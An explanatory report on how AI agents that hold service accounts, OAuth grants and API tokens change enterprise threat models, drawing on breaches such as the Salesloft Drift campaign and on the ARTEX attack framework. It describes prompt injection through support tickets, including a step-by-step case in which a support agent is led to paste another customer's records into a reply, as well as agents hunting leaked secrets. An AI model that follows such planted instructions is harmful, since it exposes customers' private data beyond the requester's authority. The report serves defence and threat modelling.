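# How AI agents that hold service accounts, OAuth grants and API tokens change enterprise threat models

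## How machine credentials work and how AI agents come to hold them

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses a series of actions and carries them out through tools to reach a goal. Companies now use agents to write code, update support tickets, query databases and manage cloud resources. These systems require proof of identity, and companies have mostly given agents the kinds they already used for ordinary programs: service accounts, OAuth grants and API tokens. Engineers designed these for software that does the same thing on every run. But an agent's actions depend on what it reads, so an attacker who can influence its reading may be able to use its access without stealing a password or exploiting a flaw.

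How much this matters depends on the threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they want, how they could get in and what the defenders trust. For a customer database, it might list a criminal with an employee's stolen password, a dishonest administrator and an unpatched flaw in the database software. The company's own billing program would normally be trusted, since it does only what its code specifies. The argument over agents is largely about whether they can be trusted in the same way.

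Suppose a company that sells business software runs a support agent. When a customer files a ticket, the agent reads it, looks the customer up in a database and posts a reply. If the ticket reports a bug, the agent also drafts a fix and opens a code change for an engineer to review. The agent needs access to a ticket system, a database and a code host, and each grants programs access in its own way.

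### Service accounts and API tokens

In security, a principal is any person or program that a system can identify and give permissions to. Identifying the caller (authentication) is separate from deciding what the caller may do (authorization). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, emphasizes this distinction because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request.

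A service account is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. An administrator creates it, gives it permissions and stores its password or key somewhere the program can read. For example, a billing program might log in to a database every night under its own name to read the day's invoices. When an employee leaves, somebody closes her accounts, but no similar event prompts anyone to close a program's account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual results: developers create long-lived credentials, embed them in configuration files and attach permissions that nobody reviews. Access that stays valid between tasks is called standing access.

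An API token, or API key, is simpler still. It is a secret string that a program sends with each request to a service, and it often has no expiry date. In *Back to the Future*, a post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that a static key does not prove identity, so any person or program that gets hold of it can call the service. They add that API keys give broad access with no means of narrowing it, although some services do let the owner attach permissions to a token. An owner in a hurry may well attach broad ones.

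Service-account secrets, API tokens and the OAuth tokens described next all count as machine credentials. The industry also speaks of non-human identities.

### The OAuth flow

Before OAuth, an application that wanted a user's data from another service commonly asked for the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes several problems with this practice. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text, and got far more access than it needed. The user could not revoke one application's access without changing the password, which revoked access for all of them. A break-in at any one application exposed all the data the password protected.

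OAuth replaces the password with an OAuth grant, a recorded permission that lets one application act on a user's or company's data in another. Hardt's specification defines four roles. In the support agent's case, the head of support is the resource owner, who can give access to the tickets. The agent's software is the client, the ticket service is the resource server, and a login service that the ticket service trusts is the authorization server.

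1. The agent's software sends the head of support's browser to the authorization server with a request for certain scopes. A scope is a set of operations that a token permits, such as reading tickets or posting replies.
2. The authorization server logs her in, shows her the request and records her consent. Her password never reaches the agent. The server sends the browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived code that works once.
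3. The software presents the code to the authorization server and receives an access token, the short-lived credential for actual requests. It may also receive a refresh token, which lasts longer.
4. The software attaches the access token to each call to the ticket service. The service validates the token and, if it passes, does what the call requests.
5. When the access token expires, the software sends the refresh token to the authorization server, and never to the ticket service, and gets a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one.

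The head of support is involved only in the early steps. After that, the software can renew its own access for as long as the refresh token lasts, which Hardt says is typically a long time, so one click on a consent screen can become standing access. Hardt's specification also defines the client credentials grant, which involves no user and is roughly the OAuth equivalent of a service account. A program presents its own credentials and gets a token for resources that it controls or that somebody has arranged for it to access beforehand.

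Most of these tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in any way that any other holder can. Its example token lasts 3,600 seconds, so a thief would have at most an hour to use it, but a thief who also takes the refresh token may have much longer.

*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) recommends sender-constrained tokens, which a service accepts only if the sender also proves that it knows a secret. These tokens help a great deal against theft, but they don't stop the rightful holder from making a call for a bad reason.

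### What the service checks, and the assumption behind it

Hardt's specification requires the receiving service to check on each call that the token is valid and unexpired and that its scope covers the requested resource. Jones and Hardt define three error codes for refused calls, one for a malformed request, one for an expired, revoked or otherwise invalid token, and one for insufficient scope. No code covers a call made for the wrong purpose, and the caller has no field for stating its purpose.

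Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend limiting each token to one service, or a small set, and to particular actions on particular resources, with the service verifying these limits on every request. Even under this stricter practice, the service is still comparing the call with a list that somebody drew up earlier. If the support agent fetches a customer's record, the request looks the same whether the agent needs the record to answer that customer or a stranger's message has prompted the agent to fetch it. Pankit Desai, who runs the security vendor Sequretek and so has a commercial interest, makes the same point in a PCQuest interview, saying that the application receives an authorized request from a valid identity.

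An ordinary program's purpose can be read from its code. A billing program reads invoices because a programmer wrote a line that reads invoices. If its service account can also read the payroll table, the extra permission goes unused unless somebody steals the credential or breaks into the program, because no line in the code reads payroll. Long-lived credentials seemed tolerable for similar reasons. The program makes the same calls every night for years, and changing its key takes work and may break it. Granting extra permissions and leaving keys unchanged both depend on the assumption that a fixed program makes a fixed set of calls, which a reviewer can inspect before anyone runs it.

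*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, observes that conventional applications take structured input, such as a button click, a form or a menu choice. Each one is a clear and auditable sign of what the user wanted. An agent may get a scanned invoice with a voice note, or a long email thread with the instruction to deal with it, and has to work out from that what the user has authorized.

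### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. A host program sends the model a goal, instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model produces a structured call containing the name of a tool and its arguments. The host executes the call with whatever credential the tool needs and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next call or a final answer. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) stress in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, that the agent may fetch new data and tools for the model many times within a single task.

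*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes an AI agent from a service account because the agent chooses its actions at runtime, from inputs the developer never saw, and can hand work to other agents. For example, when a customer reports that PDF export fails, a support agent might check which version she runs, search the code, and open a change. When another customer disputes an invoice, the same agent might read his payment history and post an explanation. No programmer wrote down either sequence. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) add in *AI Identity* that the same model can give different outputs even on identical input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

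An idle permission in the billing program stays idle because no code uses it, but an agent's model may choose any operation that its tools expose and its scopes allow, prompted by a sentence in a ticket. The standard answer to excess permission is least privilege, the rule that a principal gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose required actions are not fully predictable when it goes into service. *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, still lists the work as soliciting comments.

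The loop also separates roles that used to coincide. According to Surapani and colleagues, the party that requests a task, the party that chooses the action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. In the support agent, a customer makes the request, a model picks the call, a host program attaches the token, and the database responds. Many designs keep tokens out of the model's view. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes credential vaults that store them apart from the agent's code. This protects a token from disclosure but doesn't restrict which calls the host makes with it, because the model can use a credential it never sees.

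Connecting an agent to another system has become easy. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format through which agents find and call tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions rather than only read data. According to South, MCP's first design had no authentication. MCP now uses OAuth 2.1, a revision of the OAuth framework described above, for the link between agent and tool server. When South wrote, MCP did not yet fully standardize the next link, from the tool server to the service behind it, such as a code host, and developers often built their own solution. An agent may therefore use OAuth to reach a tool server that itself uses a stored API token to reach the service.

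### Three ways in

The tidiest arrangement is for each agent to have its own account, but in practice other programs or a whole department often share it. Citing an earlier source, Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys and that only 21.9% treat agents as independent principals. Because these figures are secondhand, they are better evidence of a pattern than of its exact size. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that helps developers across a company and runs on enterprise credentials for proprietary source code and internal services. A developer without access to a repository can ask the agent for its contents, and the agent can fetch them because the repository checks the agent's permissions, not the developer's.

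An agent can also work through a user's OAuth grant. South considers this natural because an agent that calls outside services is a client application like any other, and the existing flow handles simple cases well. But the grant tends to be broad. Desai, in PCQuest, explains that the agent receives its permissions at creation and that it is hard to define access precisely for one task. Agents' actions are also often indistinguishable from their users' actions. South calls this impersonation and would replace it with delegation, where the token names both user and agent. Token exchange can produce such a token. Some people skip the grant and give the agent their own credentials, which NIST describes as a common pattern. Others run the agent on their laptop under their own login, which lets it open whatever they can.

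The last way an agent can come to hold a credential is by finding one, without anyone deciding to grant it access. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* notes that many agent frameworks guide developers to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables, the named settings that an operating system passes to a running program. NIST adds that keys and tokens are left in clear text in configuration files, notes and logs, and warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find an orphaned credential and use it to gain more. The billing program would not open a password file that its code doesn't refer to, but an agent searching a folder for the cause of a bug may well open every file in it.

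*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the credentials that agents get today as ambient, exportable and broadly scoped bearer secrets. "Ambient" means that the access is available for any action the agent takes, without a fresh decision. The paper proposes a replacement based on hardware-held keys, so its author has a reason to emphasize the flaws of current credentials, but the criticism matches NIST's almost point by point.

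The support agent has picked up something by each of these routes.

| System | Credential | What it permits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket service | OAuth grant from the head of support | Read every ticket, post replies, change a ticket's status | Access token: one hour. Refresh token: until somebody revokes it |
| Customer database | Service account, shared with a reporting program | Read all customer records | No expiry |
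| Code host | API token that an engineer created | Read every repository, open code changes | No expiry |
| Cloud storage | API token in a configuration file in one repository | Read and overwrite nightly backups | No expiry, and nobody meant the agent to have it |

To answer a ticket, the agent needs one customer's record and perhaps one repository. Its reach, meaning everything somebody could read or change with its credentials, covers the whole customer base, all the company's code and the backups. No single administrator would find this alarming, since each sees only one row of the table. The danger comes from the combination, because the database supplies private data and the ticket service lets the agent send text to people outside the company. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* calls this danger "composition", where retrieval, summarizing and outside communication together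 form a path for data to leak.

### Prompt injection and four views of it

Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. It works because the company's instructions, the customer's ticket and the database's output all reach the model as text, and the model has no reliable way to tell which parts carry authority. Anyone could file a ticket that contains, below an ordinary complaint, a request to look up another customer's account and paste the details into the reply. If the model complies, the database and the ticket service each receive a valid token with sufficient scope, and both respond normally. Surapani and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization and a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority induces a program that has it to act for them.

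People hold four views of how agents change enterprise threat models. The most conservative is that agents have enlarged an old problem with machine credentials, and that the remedies are the ones security teams have recommended for years. Others think the new problem is misdirection, since an agent whose credentials are perfectly managed can still end up acting for whoever wrote the text it reads. Many specialists in identity standards think the problem comes from agents using borrowed identities, and want every agent to have its own identity and authority delegated by a named person. The most suspicious view treats the agent itself as a potential insider threat, a trusted party that may misuse its access with no outsider involved.

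## The view that agents inherit an old problem with machine credentials

A security reviewer would object to most of the support agent's credentials even if no language model used them. Attackers have hunted for shared, forgotten and never-expiring credentials like these for years. On the most conservative of the four views, an agent gives attackers more credentials to find and more ways to use them, but the attack and the defence are both familiar. The defence is to keep secrets out of files, replace them often, and give each one as little access as possible.

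Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, states the view most briefly, saying that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Many who argue it at length would benefit commercially if the old remedies were enough, because they already sell them. GitGuardian, the source of several figures below, sells software that finds leaked credentials. Material Security sells monitoring for OAuth grants, and Microsoft sells both a corporate login service and tools for securing it.

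Some support for this view comes from people with less at stake. In November 2026 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued an alert about AI-driven intrusions. According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, its advice includes least privilege for application permissions and scanning for exposed secrets, both of which security teams have heard many times before. In Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, a practitioner with more than thirty years of experience sees in the same intrusions the usual poor handling of secrets, only at machine speed. But the FBI's advice concerns agents that attackers run, so it supports the view only indirectly for companies' own agents.

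### Working keys in public places

An attacker can often impersonate a program by finding its credentials in an unprotected file. Infosecurity Magazine's *Azure AD Credentials Exposed in Public App Settings File* described a typical case in September 2025, which involved no AI agents. Researchers at the security firm Resecurity found a public settings file containing an application's ID and its client secret, the password the application uses to request tokens. Anybody who copied the two could sign in to Microsoft's cloud as that application and, depending on its permissions, read files and email or look for ways to gain further rights.

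Credentials often leak through public code. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article sponsored by GitGuardian, reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian benefits from large totals, and some detected secrets may no longer work. Its retest of old secrets is harder to discount. More than 64% of the secrets it confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026, so their owners had left them active for over three years.

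A worm called Shai-Hulud, which spread through software packages in late 2025, gives some idea of how many credentials pile up around one person. GitGuardian counted 33,185 secrets on 6,943 infected machines. Many of these existed in several copies, since SC Media reports nearly 300,000 occurrences, or about 43 per machine. On 44% of the machines GitGuardian found more than ten secrets. Most employees are not developers and would hold fewer, but the count also leaves out everything stored on servers and in cloud services. In a separate search of companies' identity directories, Microsoft found more than 40,000 exposed credentials across 2,500 tenants, or about 16 for each. (A tenant is one organization's own area within a shared cloud service.)

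Companies' own agents add to the number of leaked secrets. GitGuardian found that in 2025, AI-assisted code leaked secrets at roughly double the rate for GitHub as a whole. It also found 24,008 secrets in public MCP configuration files, of which only 2,117 were valid. Radware's *The New .env* is a more careful count of secrets in a smaller set of files, the instructions that developers write for agents. Radware's researchers checked by hand every finding that a language model had marked as a real or possible secret, and found about 100 live secrets.

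One of these leaks comes from a feature that only an agent would have. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the developer's permission before it runs a command. If she answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command in a settings file, along with any password the command contains. Claude Code tells Git, the version-control program, to ignore this file on her machine, but that rule isn't copied with the project. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, the security company Apiiro found public copies of the file in 103,617 repositories, and 1,994 of these (under 2%) exposed secrets, including an admin-level cloud key and the owner password of a medical-records database.

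All of this is consistent with the conservative view. An agent wrote the file, but the problem is still a password in a public place, which the owner can revoke. Secret scanners do need some work, because the common ones look for the typical format of a key and often miss a password typed into the middle of a command.

### The Salesloft Drift campaign

Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many customers of its owner, Salesloft, had used an OAuth grant to connect it to Salesforce, where companies keep their sales and support records. Drift therefore held working tokens for hundreds of organizations. The main account of the data theft that followed is *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025).

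1. By 8 August 2025 the attackers held OAuth tokens that customers had granted to Drift.
2. Until at least 18 August they presented these tokens to Salesforce and ran queries. They first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases that each customer had, and then exported records in bulk. One query asked for up to 10,000 support cases.
3. They searched the exported data for secrets that would open other systems. These included access keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a service in which companies store and analyse data.
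4. They deleted the query jobs to cover their tracks, but Salesforce's logs survived.
5. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access token and refresh token for Drift.
6. On 28 August Google widened the warning. The attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and had read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

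Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Multi-factor authentication didn't stop the attackers because they used tokens that customers had already approved instead of logging in. According to an article that Material Security contributed to The Hacker News, the attackers could reach the Salesforce data of more than 700 organizations, though some of these may have lost little. Material Security also suggests that the attackers probably got the tokens through phishing, but offers no evidence for this.

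The campaign strongly supports the conservative view because the attackers never had to mislead Drift's AI chat software or send it a message. They needed credentials that any vendor with a similar connection would have held. They also searched the support cases, which should worry the owner of the support agent from the first section, since that agent can read every ticket. People paste passwords and keys into tickets when they ask for help, so permission to read tickets can amount to permission to collect credentials.

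### The Vercel and Context.ai breach

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. Context.ai makes AI analytics software and also ran a consumer product, the AI Office Suite, which people could connect to their Google accounts. At least one Vercel employee connected it to a work account. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using both companies' bulletins and outside reporting.

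| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About February | An infostealer, a type of malware that copies saved passwords and tokens, infects a Context.ai employee's machine | Context.ai's bulletin, the security firm Hudson Rock, the news site CyberScoop |
| About March | The attacker enters Context.ai's AWS systems and takes OAuth tokens of the consumer product's users, including the Vercel employee's | Context.ai's bulletin |
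| March | The attacker uses that token to open the employee's Google Workspace account | Both companies' bulletins |
| March to April | The attacker moves into Vercel's internal systems and reads customers' environment variables | Vercel's bulletin |
| 10 April | OpenAI warns a Vercel customer that one of his API keys has leaked | One customer's post on X |
| 19 April | Vercel publishes its bulletin and its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, names Context.ai | Both public |

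Trend Micro first dated the original compromise at the start of the table to June 2024, which would have given the attacker 22 months. On 21 April, after Context.ai published its own bulletin, Trend Micro corrected the date to February 2026, which shortened the period to about two months. The entry for 10 April is also uncertain. The customer said the key had never existed outside Vercel, which would mean that somebody had it at least nine days before Vercel told customers to replace their secrets. The customer's post alone can't establish that, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew.

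Context.ai says it detected and stopped the intrusion into its AWS systems in March. It learned of the stolen tokens only through Vercel's investigation. In the meantime, the tokens still worked from elsewhere, because a bearer token does not depend on continued access to the system it was stolen from. An incident team used to evicting intruders from servers could easily consider the matter closed once the intrusion ended.

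The grant also seems far wider than an office tool used by one person would need. According to Trend Micro, it gave the attacker access to the employee's email, documents and calendar. Vercel has not disclosed how the attacker got from there into its internal systems. Once inside, the attacker could read any environment variable that a customer had not marked as sensitive, and variables were unmarked by default. Developers commonly keep database passwords and API keys in environment variables. Trend Micro contradicts itself on whether Vercel encrypted the unmarked variables in storage, but an intruder with internal access could read them either way. Vercel says the breach exposed a limited subset of customer projects.

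Rauch strongly suspects that the attackers used AI, because they moved so quickly and knew Vercel's systems so well. Speed alone is weak evidence, as ordinary scripts are fast too. Whether or not the attackers used AI, the breach can be explained by an infected laptop, a vendor that stored its users' tokens, a broad grant and a poor default setting, all of which security teams had encountered before.

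### Attackers with agents of their own

From the summer of 2026, attackers also had agents to hunt for credentials. The best known is ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses), which a developer using the name Autumn-27 published on GitHub on 26 July 2026. The operator gives it a goal in plain language. A planning agent hands out short tasks to worker agents, which carry them out with standard tools such as a command line and a web browser and add what they find to a running record. The planner reads this record to choose the next tasks. The developer withdrew the code in October after reports of abuse. By then, other users had made more than 12,000 copies, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

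On 5 November 2026 Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* described attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for the client secrets of OAuth applications. Agents then signed in as those applications and worked inside the organizations that owned them. In one case an agent took data from an Azure Key Vault, where Microsoft's cloud customers keep passwords and keys, five minutes after starting its search. Its first requests failed because they named the wrong version of the interface, but about 28 seconds later it had corrected them and got in with the same secrets, without a person's help.

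Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five-minute figure comes from a single observed case and is not an average. Reports also differ on the software involved. Help Net Security treats the case as part of an ARTEX campaign, while Cybersecurity360 notes that Microsoft attributed it to agentic tools in general.

In a sponsored article for Help Net Security, GitGuardian describes a test of the first step of such an attack. Its researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, in configuration files, on side branches and in the history of past changes. They ran a version of ARTEX with no dedicated secret scanner on the repository. Some prompts told the agent to look for secrets, and others asked only for an assessment of the repository's security. In every run in which the agent investigated, it began looking within 6 to 13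 seconds and found eight of the nine credentials. One was an AWS key that its supposed owner had deleted in the next change. The agent could still find it because Git keeps old versions of every file.

The model refused to use what it had found, so the test provides no evidence about break-ins. The test also used only one simulated repository, built by a company that sells secret detection. But the agent used only ordinary Git commands and text search, which fits the claim that a human attacker could always have done this and that the agent is only more persistent.

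On 13 November, a week after Microsoft's post, the FBI issued its alert. It said that various criminals had used ARTEX since at least August and that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* describes these as the fastest cases, not the norm. The largest campaign in the alert went through ConnectWise, which sells IT management software. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports access to more than 2,250 customer tenants, but NDTV Profit reports only attempts to sign in to that many. NDTV Profit's account is probably right, since the security firm Huntress had identified at least 162 compromised tenants, as iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*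 reports.

Other campaigns had a similar ratio of attempts to successes. The security company CrowdStrike found that a Chinese group it calls VAPOR PANDA used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in 11 days, and it confirmed activity inside nine of them. People still directed the agents at the important decisions. In a campaign by another group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940, agents tried passwords across many accounts and produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, at a peak of 2,900 a minute. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques", and Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) describes attackers using it to speed up work they were already doing.

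Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has no product to sell, reached a compatible conclusion about attack agents in general. They are easier to detect because they generate heavy traffic and touch almost everything they find, though the centre warned that this could change once someone builds a stealthier agent. Tracebit, which sells decoy credentials, found similar noise when it ran ARTEX 59 times in AWS for *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*. Every run touched a decoy, usually within five minutes.

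Holders of this view mainly concede that attacks have become faster. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* argued in April 2026 that the tempo and scale of attacks had changed, while attackers' objectives had not. A company that replaces leaked keys in a weekly maintenance window was already taking a risk before 2026, and it will usually be too late against an agent that needs five minutes.

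### What the remedies would have stopped

The remedies all address the problem that a thief can use a stolen secret for a long time. They do so at different points, and none would have stopped all of these intrusions.

Rotation means issuing a new credential and cancelling the old one, on a schedule or because somebody has discovered a leak. Yearly rotation would have cancelled every secret from 2022 that GitGuardian found still working. In the five-minute case, rotation would have helped only if the owner had replaced the secret before the agent started looking for it, because nobody could have reacted in time after that. Deleting the file alone does not help, as the recovered AWS key in GitGuardian's test shows.

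The best opportunity to rotate tokens came in March, when Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS systems. If the company had immediately cancelled every token in those systems, the Vercel employee's token would have stopped working. The attacker may already have used it by then, so this might have shortened the breach without preventing it.

Rotation can also come too late to remove an intruder. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, a Japanese account of Microsoft's analysis, describes cases in which attackers added their own credentials to a compromised application and gave it Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a Microsoft tenant. Replacing the original secret leaves these additions in place, so GitGuardian advises owners to look afterwards for new keys, accounts and role assignments. It also advises them to find out beforehand which programs depend on the old secret,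 because replacing it may otherwise cause an outage, which is one reason people put off rotation.

Short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a credential before anyone notices the theft. But short-lived access tokens alone would have done little against the attackers in the Drift campaign, who reportedly held refresh tokens, which can be exchanged for new access tokens. Hardt's specification ties a refresh token to the application that received it, so a thief may also need that application's password, but this adds little protection if the same vendor stores both.

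In their OAuth security guidance, Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend a further defence for applications that cannot keep a secret. Each time the application renews its access, the authorization server issues a new refresh token and cancels the previous one. If a thief and the real application both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a cancelled token, which alerts the server to a problem. If this rule had applied to Drift's tokens, the theft might have been detected before 20 August, provided that Drift was renewing its access regularly.

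Workload identity federation eliminates the stored secret. The platform on which a program runs, such as a cloud provider or a build service, can identify the program and sign a short statement of its identity. The program presents this statement to the service it needs to use. The service's owner has already configured it to accept that platform's statements about that program, so it returns an access token that lasts for minutes or hours. Microsoft's managed identities work on the same principle for programs in its own cloud. Infobae reports that Microsoft recommends them where a service supports them because developers then have no credential to keep in their code.

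With federation, there would have been no credential on GitHub to find in the five-minute case. Vercel customers whose applications used federation to reach their cloud accounts would have had no cloud keys among their environment variables, though they would still have needed to store a key for any service that doesn't accept federation. Federation would have helped Drift's customers less, because it replaces the password a program uses to prove its identity, whereas the attackers in that campaign took the permissions customers had given the program.

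This practice has already reached agents. Datadog's detection rule *Azure agent identity authenticated with a client secret* raises an alert when an agent in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry signs in with a client secret. Datadog expects these agents to use certificates or federated credentials, so it reasonably assumes that something has gone wrong.

The remaining remedy is the sender-constrained token, which works only with a private key that its rightful holder keeps. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend two ways to build one. In DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), the program creates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the access token. For each request, the program signs a small note containing the method, the address and the time, and the service checks that the key behind the signature matches the fingerprint. In mutual TLS, the program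 presents a certificate when it sets up the encrypted connection and proves that it has the matching private key. The service then checks that the certificate is the one named in the token.

Bound tokens would have been a good defence for Drift's customers. Larsen and colleagues list the addresses the attackers worked from, many of them exits from the Tor anonymity network, and a token bound to a key inside Drift's systems would have failed from all of them. This assumes the attackers couldn't copy the key. If a vendor stores its keys and tokens in the same place, an attacker can steal both. Hardware can prevent that by signing on request without ever releasing the key, so an attacker would have to stay inside the vendor's systems to use the tokens.

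Binding would not have helped with the client secret on GitHub, however. A program uses a client secret to request tokens, so a thief who has one can request a new token and bind it to his own key. Binding helps only once the application stops using a password to prove its identity.

Together, the cases support the claim that known practice would have contained most of the damage. They offer less evidence about whether companies will follow it. In Material Security's research, 80% of security leaders called unmanaged OAuth grants a critical or significant risk, while 45% of organizations did nothing to monitor them at scale and another 33% relied on manual work such as spreadsheets. Material Security sells an alternative to that manual work, so the exact numbers deserve some suspicion. But GitGuardian's retest also suggests that companies neglect known fixes. The remedy for a leaked key was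 well known in 2022, and most of the keys still worked in 2026. A security team that accepts that agents inherit an old problem still has to explain why agents would make it adopt practices that a decade of warnings did not.

### When nothing is stolen

The main objection to this view is that an attacker may not need to steal a credential. Suppose the cloud platform verifies a support agent's identity, the agent's tokens expire after ten minutes and are bound to a key held in hardware, and no secrets are stored in files. A stranger's ticket asking for another customer's data can still mislead the model. These safeguards are meant to stop anyone else from using the agent's credential, but here the agent itself is using it.

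Some evidence suggests that attackers prefer routes other than credential abuse when the target is an AI system. In Microsoft's data from AI applications on Azure, identity and credential abuse made up 10% of observed attack activity, compared with 52% for malicious link injection, 16% for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) and 12% for the abuse of tools and agents. These figures measure activity, not damage, and one stolen administrator's key can easily matter more than many failed jailbreaks. The categories also overlap. Microsoft (2026) found that a coding agent could expose an automated workflow's secrets after reading untrusted text on GitHub, so attackers may be able to steal credentials by misdirecting an agent.

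Those who hold this view reply that the harm depends on the credentials and permissions within the agent's reach, even though the trigger varies. GitGuardian makes this argument in a review of three 2026 security disclosures involving coding agents, in one of which an attacker could get an agent to read private code with permissions it already had. For the support agent, this means that the stranger's ticket is dangerous only because the database account can read every customer's record. If the agent received a token for each ticket that covered only the record of the customer who filed it, the database would refuse requests for anyone else's, however thoroughly the ticket had misled the model.

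This reply seems right, but it changes what the view recommends. It relies entirely on least privilege, not on rotation, federation or bound tokens, and somebody has to decide what the agent will need for a ticket before the agent reads it.

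## The view that an authorized agent can be misdirected by what it reads

Limiting a token to one customer's record would reduce the damage a misdirected agent can do, but it would not prevent the misdirection. Many security researchers think misdirection is what is really new about agents, because the attacker needs no credential. Programmers have known the underlying problem as the confused deputy since 1988, and the original case shows why the obvious fixes fail.

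### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. That directory contained the company's billing records.

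One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission to write there, not the customer's, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse any file name in the system directory, but somebody might have a legitimate reason to send output there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but then the engineers would have to change the compiler whenever they added another sensitive file. Hardy says the code was correct until the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. To notice the mistake, they would have had to examine every situation in which it wrote a file.

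He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It needed the customer's authority to write debugging output and its own to write statistics, but it couldn't specify to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a way to choose between them, so that a request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the fix didn't extend easily to permissions for things other than files.

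Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Hardy's company sold an operating system built this way, but the reasoning holds for other systems too.

The support agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds a service account that can read every customer record, and it works on behalf of a customer who is entitled to see only her own. When it queries the database, the database checks only the service account's permissions. The agent's case is harder in one respect, because it takes in whole paragraphs and any sentence may affect which tool it uses next. The compiler accepted the customer's input at one known point, a file name, so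 a programmer could at least reason about what might go wrong there.

### The ticket attack, step by step

Suppose an attacker signs up as a customer and files a ticket about PDF exports. Below the complaint, he writes that support is merging two accounts and that the reply must include the contact details and recent invoices of another customer, whom he names. The model follows the instruction.

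| Step | Credential | What the system checks | Why the check passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker files the ticket | His own customer login | Whether he may file tickets | Every customer may |
| The agent fetches the ticket | OAuth access token from the head of support | Whether the token is valid and its scope covers reading tickets | It is, and it does |
| The model calls the customer lookup with the other customer's name | None yet | Whether the tool exists and the arguments have the right format | The tool accepts any customer's name |
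| The database returns the record | Service account | Whether this account may read customer records | It may read all of them |
| The agent posts the reply | The same OAuth token | Whether its scope covers posting replies | It does |
| The attacker opens his ticket | His own customer login | Whether the ticket belongs to him | It does |

Each check works as its designers intended. The exchange is wrong because the agent fetched the record of a customer other than the one who filed the ticket, and neither the database nor the ticket service has both facts. The host program, which runs the model's tool calls, has both. A developer could add a rule there that the lookup may return only the record of the customer who filed the ticket, but would need a similar rule for every tool and every kind of task.

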